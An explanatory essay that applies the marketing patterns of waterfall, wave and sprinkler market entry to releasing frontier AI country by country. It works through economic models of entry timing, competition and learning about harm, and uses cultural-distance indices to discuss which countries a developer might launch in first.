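# Releasing frontier AI country by country: waterfall, wave and sprinkler entry as ways to learn from incidents

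## The three entry patterns and the idea of using them for AI safety

A company that sells in many countries has to decide, for each new product, when each country gets it. Writers on international marketing distinguish three patterns. In waterfall entry the company launches in one country first and in the others one after another. In wave entry it launches in successive groups of countries, with a pause between groups. In sprinkler entry it launches in all target countries at about the same time. (The waterfall of marketing has nothing to do with the waterfall model of software development, which divides programming work into fixed phases.)

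The same patterns could serve as safety policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A developer would release a new model in one country or a few, watch what goes wrong, and fix the model before releasing it to the rest of the world.

Suppose a company plans to release a new AI assistant in twenty countries. Under waterfall entry, it might launch in one country every three months, so the twentieth would get the assistant four years and nine months after the first. Under wave entry, it might launch in four groups of five countries, six months apart. Under sprinkler entry, it would launch in all twenty in the same week.

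| Pattern | Countries open at launch | Countries open after ten months | Last country opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 1 | 4 | Month 57 |
| Wave | 5 | 10 | Month 18 |
| Sprinkler | 20 | 20 | At launch |

A stage is one step of such a release, defined by which countries or users have access and how long it is until the next step. The first market is the country or countries that get the product before the others. It is one country in the waterfall example and five in the wave example. Sprinkler entry has no first market, so no country can learn from another's experience before its own release.

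For safety, the length of the gaps between launches matters more than the name of the pattern, because the names describe the order of entry but not its speed. A waterfall with one week between countries would reach all twenty in nineteen weeks, long before the wave in the table. A sprinkler launch doesn't have to be simultaneous either. Welt der BWL, a German teaching site for business students, allows it one to two years to reach all its markets. By that standard, an AI developer that took a year to enter twenty countries would be using a sprinkler launch, but it would still have months of experience from the first country before it entered the last.

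### Where the terms come from

Before these names were in use, *Market expansion strategies in multinational marketing* (Ayal and Zif, 1979) drew a similar distinction between "market concentration" and "market diversification". *Foreign expansion strategy and performance* (Mas-Ruiz, Nicolau-Gonzálbez and Ruiz-Moreno, 2002) explains that a concentrating firm puts its marketing effort into a few key countries and adds others gradually, while a diversifying firm enters many countries quickly and divides its effort among them. The older terms therefore cover how much effort a firm puts into each country as well as when it enters.

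Ayal and Zif thought that neither strategy was best for every firm. According to Mas-Ruiz and colleagues, Ayal and Zif favoured diversification when a firm has money and staff to spare, when its present markets grow slowly or have unstable demand, or when its product needs little change from country to country. An AI model that runs on its developer's servers fits the last condition well, since the developer can serve a new country without building a factory or redesigning the product. Their 1979 framework therefore gives developers some commercial reason to release such a model widely and fast.

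Kenichi Ohmae, who ran the Tokyo office of the consulting firm McKinsey, popularized the word "waterfall". In *Waterfall and sprinkler new-product strategies in competitive global markets*, Kalish, Mahajan and Muller (1995) credit him with the model, in which innovations trickle down from the most to the least technologically advanced countries. Ohmae may not have coined the term, since Thomas (1985) writes in a review of Ohmae's book *Triad Power*, published that year, that "some" use it for the traditional path of a multinational from its home market to other developed countries and then to developing ones.

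Ohmae thought this path was out of date. In *Triad Power*, Ohmae (1985) argued that innovation in industries such as computers and consumer electronics had become too fast for firms to test the home market before going abroad. As Thomas reports the argument, foreign rivals could catch up in months, so a firm could no longer exploit an invention at home first. In *Becoming a Triad Power*, Ohmae (1986) added the rising cost of research, the growing need for capital, converging consumer tastes and protectionism. He thought all these pressures forced a global company to have a presence inside Japan, Europe and the United States. Kalish and colleagues quote his advice, a "simultaneous world attack", and call it the sprinkler strategy.

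By then, firms had been taking new products abroad faster for decades. Kalish and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Davidson and Harrigan of 733 new products from 44 American multinationals. Of the products introduced between 1945 and 1950, 5 to 6 per cent reached a foreign market within a year of their American launch, compared with 38.7 per cent of those introduced between 1971 and 1975.

Introductory guides to market entry list wave entry as a third option, but researchers have mostly not used the category. Rubera, Griffith and Yalcinkaya (2012) note in *Technological and Design Innovation Effects in Regional New Product Rollouts* that researchers traditionally divide launches into simultaneous and sequential ones. The full title of *Launching new products in international markets* (Cho, Lee and Jeong, 2022) still contrasts only waterfall and sprinkler. Welt der BWL describes a mixture of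 the two that closely resembles a wave, in which a company launches first in the United States and then in all the relevant European markets at once.

Firms devised these patterns to earn more, not to learn about harm. In the model by Kalish and colleagues, for instance, a firm picks the entry date that maximises the present value of its cash flow. According to Rubera and colleagues, a slow launch lowers initial costs, lets income from early countries pay for later ones, simplifies coordination and gives the firm time to modify the product. A fast launch brings economies of scale and gives imitators less time. It also shrinks the grey market, in which people obtain a product that the company does not yet sell in their country. However, it leaves the company little or no time to learn from mistakes.

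Welt der BWL comes closest in marketing to the safety idea when it remarks that a waterfall firm can correct the errors of its first entry before the next one and, in the extreme case, stop expanding. These are commercial errors, such as a wrong price or a weak distributor, which a company discovers in its own sales figures and has every reason to correct. But harm to a user, or to someone who never bought the product, may not show up in the company's accounts.

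### What a developer releases

Frontier AI products take four main forms, and a developer often offers the same model in several. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers or a cloud provider's, and other companies' programs send it requests over the internet. An app lets people chat with a model on a phone or a website. An agent carries out tasks on other computers, such as browsing, sending email, or writing and running code. Finally, some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run.

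To release a product country by country, a developer has to know roughly where its users are, block people outside the countries in the current stage, and be able to change or withdraw the product later. With an app, it can attempt all of this through geofencing, which limits access by location. The developer infers a user's location from signals such as network address, payment card or phone number.

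A hosted model is harder to confine because the developer reaches the public through other businesses. The developer may know that its customer is a software firm in Canada without knowing that the firm's app serves people in Kenya. With an agent, the user may be in the first market while the agent operates a server on another continent, so restricting who may use it doesn't restrict which places its mistakes affect.

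Waterfall and wave entry are options only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are downloadable, anyone who has the file can copy it across any border, so a launch in one country is in effect a launch in all of them. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model or take it back. A developer could still host a model country by country and publish the weights at the end, but that last step would be irreversible.

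### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction caused harm or nearly did. This includes deliberate misuse, where the system works as its developer intended but a person does damage with it, and close calls, such as a wrong dose that a nurse catches in time. A weakness that a tester finds in a laboratory is not yet an incident, because it hasn't caused or nearly caused harm.

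An example of a frequent, mild incident is a shop's AI assistant telling a customer she has sixty days to return a pair of shoes when she has thirty, so that she loses the price of the shoes. Errors like this could happen thousands of times a day, and hardly anyone would report them. A rare, severe incident might involve a person with little technical skill using an agent to break into a hospital's network, forcing the hospital to turn ambulances away. Everyone would notice that, although investigators might take some time to find out that an AI system had played a part.

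Wrong answers about returns will turn up within days in the first market, whatever the country, but it will be difficult to get anyone to record them. The attack on the hospital would be impossible to overlook, but it may not happen in the first market before the model is released in the next countries.

An incident is also distinct from the fault that causes it, which is what the developer repairs. Users of the same version share its faults, so a single fault can produce ten thousand incidents.

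### The proposal and what it needs

Under the proposal, the developer releases its product in one market first. When things go wrong there, the developer receives reports, finds the cause and fixes it, perhaps by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a function. If it can't fix the problem, it halts the release. Later countries get either the repaired product or none, so they avoid the harm.

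The twenty-country example shows how large the gain could be. Suppose the assistant has a harmful fault and the developer halts it four months after launch. Measured in country-months (one country with access for one month), the fault has had 80 in which to do damage under sprinkler entry, 20 under wave entry and 5 under waterfall entry, with four in the first country and one in the second. If harm is proportional to country-months, waterfall entry prevents about 94 per cent of the harm that would occur under sprinkler entry.

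That figure takes a good deal for granted. The proposal works only under five conditions:

1. Access stays inside the border. If people elsewhere can easily get at the product, the stage exists only on paper.
2. People notice incidents. Someone has to recognise that an AI system was involved and record the event while the stage still lasts. The share of incidents that reach someone who records them is the reporting fraction.
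3. Findings carry over. The faults that show up in the first country have to be the ones that matter in the next, and a repair that works in one language and one health system has to work in another.
4. Harm grows with the number of countries served. If a handful of users in one country can do damage all over the world, closing the other nineteen protects very little.
5. Someone acts on the data. A developer or a regulator has to be able and willing to hold back the next stage, and to do it soon. The time between the first recorded incident and an effective fix or halt is the response lag.

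The 94 per cent figure also depends on the example's assumption that the developer halts the product in month four whichever pattern it chose. But a product with fewer users also produces fewer incidents to notice. Suppose instead that the fault comes to light only after 80 country-months of use. Sprinkler entry reaches that total in four months. Wave entry takes eleven months and has ten countries open by then, and waterfall entry takes a little over twenty months and has seven. The harm before discovery is the same in all three cases.

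Staging still reduces harm during the response lag. If the repair takes one month and no new country opens in the meantime, the fault runs for another 20 country-months under sprinkler entry, 10 under wave entry and 7 under waterfall entry. This brings the totals to 100, 90 and 87 country-months, so the waterfall's advantage over the sprinkler falls from 94 per cent to 13 per cent.

The value of starting in one country depends heavily on whether a fault takes time or a large number of users to appear. Some harms take months to develop however many people use the product, for example when users slowly come to rely on bad advice. A long first stage in one country can reveal those harms while few people are exposed. A fault that affects one user in ten million will stay hidden until roughly ten million people have used the product, so a small first market mostly delays its discovery. The developer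 can improve these odds by monitoring one country more closely than it could monitor twenty, so that it needs fewer incidents to recognise a fault.

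## How long to wait before the next country

Waiting longer between the first and second launch gives a developer more time to find faults, but it also postpones revenue and gives rivals an opportunity. Marketing researchers studied this choice long before anyone applied it to AI. They saw a commercial reason to wait, since success in one country can make a product easier to sell in the next. Kalish and colleagues modelled this effect in 1995. In their main example, waiting benefits a company very little, and a company with even one rival does not wait.

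### A model of the wait

Their starting point is an equation that Bass proposed in 1969 for the spread of a new durable product, such as a television, within one country. For the first market it reads:

dx/dt = (a + b·x/N)(N − x)

Here x is the number of people who have bought the product by time t, N is the number who will ever buy it, and dx/dt is the rate of new purchases. The second bracket is the number of eventual buyers who haven't bought yet, and each of them buys at a rate with two parts. The coefficient of innovation, a, reflects buying without looking to others. The coefficient of imitation, b, reflects following earlier buyers, which has more effect as the share who have bought, x/N, grows. When a is small, sales start slowly, speed up as buyers accumulate and fall once few people are left to buy.

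The equation for the second country has one extra term:

dy/dt = (α + β·y/M + δ·x/N)(M − y)·u

The symbols y, M, α and β are the second country's equivalents of x, N, a and b. The switch u is zero until the firm enters, at time T, and one afterwards. The extra term, δ·x/N, is the lead effect. People in the second country see that the product works in the first, regard it as less risky and buy it sooner. In one run of the model, a firm that entered two periods after its home launch reached peak sales of 18,840 units seven periods after entry. A firm that waited four periods reached a peak of 20,213 units six periods after entry.

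Set against this faster start are the profits that the firm postpones, which it discounts at its cost of capital, r. Entry also has a fixed cost, F. Kalish and colleagues treat F as a steady payment of rF per period, like the interest on a loan, which begins when the firm enters. The best entry date for a firm without rivals is the time T at which

rF = (α + δ·x(T)/N)·M·(h + μ(T))

The first bracket multiplied by M is the rate at which people would buy at the moment of entry, h is the profit on each sale, and μ is the value to the firm of the later sales that one more adopter leads to. The firm therefore enters once its new adopters are worth as much per period as the payment on its entry cost. Soon after the home launch x is small, so the right-hand side may be less than that payment, in which case the firm waits.

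Two extreme cases need no waiting date. If the right-hand side exceeds rF at the start, the firm enters both countries at once, which is sprinkler entry. If rF is greater than (α + δ)·M·h, the firm never enters the foreign country, because foreign sales wouldn't rise enough even if everyone in the home market had bought.

A firm that can enter a country at no cost has no reason to wait, however strong the lead effect. An AI developer that already runs a hosted model can often enter another country at little cost, though it still has to pay for translation, legal advice and any approval that local law requires. A regulator that demands a safety assessment before launch raises the entry cost F, and so lengthens the wait that is most profitable for the firm.

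### What a rival does to the wait

Kalish and colleagues then add a second firm. Both firms already sell in the first market and must decide when to enter the second. Each customer buys only once, so a sale by one firm is a permanent loss to the other. In their main example, each country has 300,000 potential buyers, the innovation coefficients are 0.001, the imitation coefficients are 0.6 and the lead parameter δ is 0.5. Each sale earns a dollar, entry costs 30,000 dollars and the cost of capital is 8 per cent per period.

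The payment rF is then 2,400 dollars. Without μ in the entry condition, the right-hand side reaches that sum when 1.4 per cent of the home market has bought the firm's product. A positive μ makes entry earlier. Even without competition, then, the firm enters the next country when adoption at home has barely begun.

The table gives the value of both countries together to each firm, in dollars. Period 1 means immediate entry.

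| Firm 1 enters | Firm 2 enters | Value to firm 1 | Value to firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 4 | Period 4 | 114,455 | 114,455 |
| Period 3 | Period 4 | 119,286 | 109,610 |
| Period 3 | Period 3 | 114,395 | 114,395 |
| Period 2 | Period 3 | 118,637 | 109,900 |
| Period 2 | Period 2 | 114,102 | 114,102 |
| Period 1 | Period 2 | 117,889 | 109,847 |
| Period 1 | Period 1 | 113,596 | 113,596 |

If the firms can agree on a common date, they do best to enter in period 4. By period 5, the value to each firm has fallen to 114,268 dollars. But entering in period 4 earns each firm only 859 dollars, or 0.76 per cent, more than entering in period 1. A firm that breaks the agreement and enters one period early gains 4,831 dollars, more than five times as much, and almost all of it comes from its rival. The rival then does better to enter early too, which gives either firm a reason to move one period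 earlier again. This continues until both enter in period 1. Neither firm can do better by waiting alone, since one that held back until period 2 would get 109,847 dollars instead of 113,596.

With a smaller foreign market, competing firms still wait before entering. When Kalish and colleagues cut the market to 100,000 buyers, a third of the home market, both firms entered in period 2 and earned 62,420 dollars each. A firm that entered alone in period 1 would have earned 109 dollars less. Competition still shortened the wait, because each firm would have earned 64,984 dollars, about 4 per cent more, if both had waited until period 4.

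The model has no term for harm. A customer injured by the product counts the same as a satisfied one, and the lead effect is always positive. Kalish and colleagues mention that the effect could be negative but leave that case out. It might be negative if bad news from the first market put people off elsewhere.

Entering one period ahead of a rival might raise a firm's expected bill for compensation, fines and lost customers. That increase would have to exceed 4,831 dollars, or 4.2 per cent of everything the firm expects to earn in both countries, to make the head start unprofitable at every step in the table. Harm to people who can't make the firm pay adds nothing to the bill.

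### Seven conditions, applied to frontier AI

Kalish and colleagues changed the numbers in the example and found seven conditions under which firms still choose waterfall entry. They thought most of these conditions had become rare by 1995.

| Condition | When the wait begins in the example | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The product has a long life | Innovation and imitation coefficients fall by more than 48 per cent | No, if the product is a single model |
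| The foreign market is small | Fewer than 113,000 buyers, against 300,000 at home | Yes, for most single countries |
| Foreign demand grows slowly | Imitation coefficient abroad below 0.333 instead of 0.6 | Probably not |
| Foreign buyers are slow to try new products | Innovation coefficient abroad below 0.00002 instead of 0.001 | Probably not |
| Foreign rivals are weak | With a weak enough rival, the firms enter in periods 2 and 3 | Rarely |
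| Rivals cooperate | They agree on period 4 | Partly, on development |
| The firm has a monopoly abroad | No figure | No |

Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition of a long product life. Under Bass's equation, a single seller with the example's coefficients needs about 14 periods to reach 90 per cent of its buyers. Waiting begins to pay when reaching them takes more than 27 periods. With a discount rate of 8 per cent, a period is most naturally a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 three months later. At that pace, the twenty-country waterfall with three months between launches would bring a different model to every country, and the incident reports from the first country would concern a model its developer had since replaced.

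The lead effect makes little difference for a chat service that is already open in most of the world, because the service has few countries left to enter. This is true even though the service lasts for years, and a developer might answer that the service is its product, not the model inside it.

Demand does not look slow either. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier technology. That total is worldwide, and adoption in some countries may be far slower. Still, the lag in the example is extreme, because neither firm waits until the coefficient for willingness to try new products falls to a fiftieth of its value in the home country.

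Most countries are small enough to meet the second condition, but it is a reason to wait only when entry is expensive. Firms delay entering a small market because a few buyers take longer to justify the fixed cost. If launching in Portugal costs a developer almost nothing, the country's size is no reason to wait.

The condition about cooperation has changed most recently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But they were discussing how fast to build models, and a developer could slow development while still launching each finished model everywhere at once.

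The example probably overstates the pressure to enter quickly, because its customers buy once and a firm that enters later can't win them. Someone who subscribes to an AI assistant by the month can switch to a later entrant. The pressure is closer to that in the example when businesses build a model into their own software, because they would have to rewrite and retest the software to switch.

### What companies have done

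Records of actual launches are less one-sided than the model. The American products that Davidson and Harrigan traced went abroad increasingly quickly, but even in the early 1970s most did not reach a foreign market within a year. Most firms were still using something like waterfall entry, usually starting with English-speaking countries. We can't tell from these records whether the faster launches earned more.

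Tellis, Stremersch and Yin recommended waterfall entry in 2003, after studying 137 launches of ten kinds of durable goods, from refrigerators to CD players, in sixteen Western European countries. They measured the time to "takeoff", the point at which slow early sales rise sharply. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *European Economies Show Dramatic Differences in Innovativeness, Says Operations Research Study* (2003), gives an average of six years, with 3.3 years in Denmark and 9.3 in Portugal. A takeoff in one country made takeoffs in others more likely, which supports the lead effect.

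The researchers' main argument for waiting is that managers face pressure inside the company to kill a product that hasn't taken off. If they launch it first in a few countries where it is likely to succeed early, they can defend it and use those sales to forecast demand elsewhere. According to INFORMS, the researchers also observed that most European marketers did not launch gradually and that products failed as a result.

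This argument applies poorly to frontier AI, because a leading model doesn't need six years to attract users. Even within the European data, the mean was two years for entertainment and information products, against eight for kitchen and laundry appliances. Using early sales to forecast later ones transfers better. The safety proposal would have a developer use incidents in the first countries to predict incidents in later ones, much as it might use this year's sales in Denmark to predict next year's in Spain.

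Evidence for the lead effect is mixed. Kalish and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Eliashberg and Helsen, who detected it in many countries for black-and-white television but in only a few for colour. Perhaps colour television surprised people less because they were already familiar with television. If so, the effect should also weaken with each new version of an AI assistant.

Cho and colleagues' 2022 survey of 171 small and medium Korean firms fits the model on competition. Firms that faced intense competition were more likely to choose sprinkler entry, as were firms that already did more of their business abroad. Firms in turbulent foreign markets were more likely to choose waterfall entry. Cho and colleagues conclude that each strategy suits the circumstances in which firms tended to choose it, but they used logistic regression to explain which strategy a firm chose, so the results show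 what firms chose more directly than whether it worked.

Frontier AI has both intense competition, which the survey links to faster entry, and turbulent markets, which it links to waiting. The survey's published summary doesn't show which effect is stronger for a company many times larger than those in the sample. The firms that waited in turbulent markets had a motive close to that of the safety proposal, since a company that can't predict conditions abroad learns something by expanding slowly.

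### When time teaches about harm

Economists have since built models in which a technology may turn out to be harmful and society learns about this as it goes. They disagree about whether learning should lead a planner who cared about everyone to release the technology more slowly or more quickly.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Some sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

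Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. The longer none occurs, the less likely it seems. If p is the probability that one will ever come, then

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one. The planner lets a sector adopt when the extra output it would produce now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is p times λ, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the discounted value of the output and damages at stake. As p falls, the planner admits sectors with larger possible damages. Adoption starts slowly and usually accelerates later.

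In the paper's numerical example, p begins at 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors using the technology get stuck, and damages are one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress slows adoption because the damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come.

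The wait is so long because p falls slowly. Its equation gives 20 per cent at the start, 19.8 per cent after three months without a disaster, 19.2 per cent after a year and 13.2 per cent after ten years. If learning about AI were this slow, a developer would learn almost nothing about the worst risks by pausing for a few months between countries.

If the sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are treated as countries, which they do not do, the result is a waterfall that starts with the countries where possible damages are smallest. The first countries would get the benefits sooner, but later countries would learn nothing from them, because in the model p falls at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does.

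Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave to future work "experimentation", in which a few sectors adopt early so that others can learn. This is the case closest to releasing AI in a first market.

The model also needs a figure for the damage in advance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) criticizes the model because its planner learns whether a disaster is coming but never how bad it would be. A regulator who badly overestimated the damage would hold back a useful technology for decades, and in this model no amount of waiting would correct the estimate. Acemoglu and Lensman reply in part that regulators already act on rough knowledge of this kind, as when the European Union treats some uses of AI as high-risk.

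### When use teaches about harm

Gans changed the assumption about where knowledge comes from. In the basic version of his model there are two periods, and the planner chooses what share of the economy, x, adopts AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period is also x. After a quiet first period, the probability of harm falls from p to

p(1 − x)/(1 − px)

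With no adoption the quiet period teaches nothing, and with full adoption it proves that AI is safe.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. If there were nothing to learn, it would be right to adopt only when p was below one third. Now let p be 40 per cent and let the planner withdraw AI if harm appears. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 60 per cent chance that AI proves safe and goes on to yield its benefit, which is worth 0.54 today. The planner comes out 0.34 ahead and should adopt everywhere at once. With these numbers that remains true until p reaches 49 per cent. (The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign where its own derivation gives a plus, and the figures here follow the derivation.)

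The answer changes if adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers, the best share to adopt in the first period is 59 per cent when p is 30 per cent, and 46 per cent when p is 35 per cent. A partial release is best here because it produces information without committing everyone. Without any learning, the planner would adopt everywhere in the first case and nowhere in the second. Gans lets x stand for the scope of adoption as well as its scale, so one could read the results as opening about twelve countries out of twenty in the first case and about nine in the second.

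Gans also ran his model under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that harm comes to light without adoption, which he calls "lab learning". The table compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if there were no learning. An optimistic planner is one who would expect AI to do more good than harm even without learning.

| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
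|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab, without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

So the disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether people can discover harms only by using the product, and whether a country can stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms as time passes and that adoption is hard to undo, so waiting has little downside and haste is dangerous. Gans shows that if people learn through use, waiting delays the learning too. If withdrawal is also easy, haste has little downside.

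Frontier AI doesn't fit either case neatly. A developer can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon, but a school that has rebuilt its teaching around an assistant may not give it up easily. Laboratory tests can find some faults before anyone uses the product, while others appear only after months of use. Gans's model doesn't account separately for the length of use. It assumes that harm either shows up by the end of the first period or stays hidden, so it assigns no added value to a longer first stage in a small country.

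In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or get more of the gain than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case over what the firm might know and want.

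Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely. If it scales more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because it values keeping its options open, and this caution also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the rules that do best in this sense, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon.

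A limit on how many countries a developer may enter each quarter would be a crude version of such a cap. Under a fixed timetable, by contrast, the developer enters the next group of countries on the planned date regardless of what happened in the first. Wave entry fits the theory only if the size of the next group and the length of the pause depend on what the developer learned from the last group.

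None of this determines how many months to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the values their result depends on. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies a game-theoretic model to real releases of frontier models, but its figures for AI capabilities come from a panel of language models because nobody can observe capabilities directly.

### Who would choose to wait

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt a technology sooner than a planner who cares about everyone would. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the sectors where a disaster would hurt society most may not be those where it would hurt the adopting firm most. A tax at the same rate in every sector can delay adoption but can't change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors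 adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. The equivalent for countries would be to choose the first group for its low exposure to harm, whatever its commercial appeal.

Companies might also hold back without being told to. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, each choosing how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the better of the two models gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the kind of stable outcome they study, the firms race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either if it is in between.

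In the example of Kalish and colleagues, a firm gains from every early launch. Here, a reckless firm endangers its own future as well as its rival's, which gives it a reason to hold back. But this reason applies only if a disaster would hurt both firms, as it would if governments responded by shutting down every AI service. Thousands of wrong answers about refunds would not have that effect, and neither would a scandal that sent one firm's customers to the other.

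Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, since one firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. An agreement about country launches would be less exposed to this problem, because a company can train a model in secret for months but can hardly launch one in Brazil without its rivals noticing.

If only one developer waits, people in the later countries may use something else. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem for open-weight releases. Withholding a model delays only those who can't get a comparable one elsewhere, and well-funded attackers may find a substitute sooner than the people defending ordinary networks. Commey's baseline figures, which are assumed rather than measured, are that an attacker needs 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and a defender 1.43. At those rates,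 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have one within a year. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because withholding still stops casual misusers who have no other source. But a developer that keeps a model out of a country for a year should expect to hold back the most capable attackers less than the defenders.

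## Which countries go first

Companies that launch in stages have traditionally started with countries similar to their own, and researchers have spent decades trying to measure that similarity. Developers of frontier AI have mostly launched nearly everywhere at once, leaving out for a time the places where a launch looks legally risky. Neither approach is likely to lead a developer to start in the country where it would learn most about harm.

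### Starting close to home

The classic account of how firms expand abroad is *The Internationalization Process of the Firm* (Johanson and Vahlne, 1977), from Uppsala University in Sweden. It models a firm that gradually learns about a foreign market by operating there, and commits more to the market as its knowledge grows. Expansion is a way of learning in this model, as it is in the safety proposal. But Johanson and Vahlne concentrated on a firm's growing involvement in a single country, so the knowledge is mostly about how to do business there.

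The Uppsala researchers explained firms' choice of countries by "psychic distance", which Johanson and Wiedersheim-Paul defined in 1975 as everything that prevents or disturbs the flow of information between a firm and a market. Beugelsdijk, Ambos and Nell (2018), in *Conceptualizing and measuring distance in international business research*, trace the idea to Beckerman, who suggested in 1956 that it partly explained which European countries traded with each other. The Uppsala measure combined a country's income per head and level of education with its differences from Sweden in language and culture. It also included imports, as a sign of how much information already flowed. On this account, a Swedish firm would try Norway before Brazil.

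The 1975 definition fits incident reports well. Suppose a pharmacist in Oslo notices that an AI assistant has recommended a dangerous dose. Her report has to reach an engineer in San Francisco in a form the engineer can use, and an unfamiliar language or health system can prevent that. A developer that starts close to home should therefore hear about more of what goes wrong. But it will already know about many of these faults, because people who resemble its home users tend to run into the same ones. Reports from more distant countries would teach it more, but they are harder to get.

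The theory has a weaker record as a description of what firms do. Beugelsdijk and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Håkanson and Kappen, who argue that the theory's predictions lack robust empirical support. Psychic distance also originally meant something people perceive, but the Uppsala measure replaced their perceptions with national statistics.

In 2001 the strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat divided the distance between countries into four kinds: cultural, administrative, geographic and economic. Some matter much more than others for a hosted AI model.

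| Kind of distance | Examples | Effect on launching a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Language, values, customs | Changes what people ask, which errors matter and who complains |
| Administrative | Laws, regulators, political ties | Can delay or prevent the launch |
| Geographic | Miles, time zones | Very little |
| Economic | Incomes, infrastructure | Changes who can pay and what devices they use |

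Beugelsdijk and colleagues point out that a large economic distance can be an opportunity as well as a cost. For example, a developer may have to adapt its product for a poorer country, but if wages are lower there, it could hire more people to read incident reports than it could at home for the same money.

### Putting a number on culture

Researchers have measured cultural distance more often than the other three kinds, and their standard tool is an index that Kogut and Singh introduced in 1988. Kogut and Singh were studying how firms enter a foreign market, for instance by buying a local company or starting a joint venture with one. They were not ranking countries for a product launch, but their index can be used to rank countries.

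The data come from Geert Hofstede, a psychologist at IBM. According to Boyd, in *Hofstede’s Cultural Attitudes Research*, Hofstede collected answers from more than 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions between 1967 and 1973. He scored each place on four dimensions, which LibreTexts' *Hofstede’s dimensions of culture theory* explains roughly as follows:

- Power distance is how far people with little power expect and accept inequality.
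- Individualism is how far people put their own interests ahead of their group's.
- Masculinity is how sharply a society separates men's and women's roles, and how much it values competition and material success.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how threatening people find the unknown.

The Kogut–Singh index for countries A and B is

D = ¼ · Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)² / Vᵢ

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two countries' scores on dimension i, and Vᵢ is the variance of that dimension across all places in the data. Dividing by the variance stops a dimension from counting more just because its scores are more spread out. The last step is to average the four results.

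The table shows this calculation comparing the United States with Canada and with South Korea, using the scores in LibreTexts and variances computed from all 53 places.

| Dimension | United States | Canada | South Korea | Variance | Result for Canada | Result for South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 39 | 60 | 476 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Individualism | 91 | 80 | 18 | 646 | 0.19 | 8.25 |
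| Masculinity | 62 | 52 | 39 | 337 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 48 | 85 | 591 | 0.01 | 2.57 |
| A quarter of the total | | | | | 0.12 | 3.31 |

South Korea's cultural distance from the United States is about 27 times Canada's, and individualism alone accounts for more than 60 per cent of the Korean figure. The index is 0.02 for Australia, 0.08 for Great Britain, 0.40 for Germany, 1.48 for India, 1.51 for France and 2.59 for Japan. An American developer that followed it would release first in Australia, then Britain, then Canada, and would learn little that it hadn't already learned at home.

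The ranking changes once the developer has launched somewhere else. Beugelsdijk and colleagues describe "added distance", the distance from a new country to the nearest one where the firm already operates. The index between Taiwan and South Korea is only 0.14. For a developer already in Taiwan, South Korea is about as small a step as Canada is for one that has launched only in the United States. A developer could therefore open one distant country early and use it as a base for its neighbours, instead of working outward from home.

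### What the index misses

The figure of 27 is so large partly because the formula averages squared differences without taking a square root. With the root, South Korea would be about five times as far away as Canada. A company that used the index only to rank countries would get the same order either way. The difference matters to anyone who treats the number as an amount of risk or sets the length of a stage in proportion to it.

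Adding up the four dimensions also hides how countries differ. India and France are both about 1.5 from the United States on the index, but India's distance comes almost entirely from power distance and individualism, while the largest part of France's comes from uncertainty avoidance. India and France are also 1.27 from each other, so a developer would be wrong to treat them as interchangeable.

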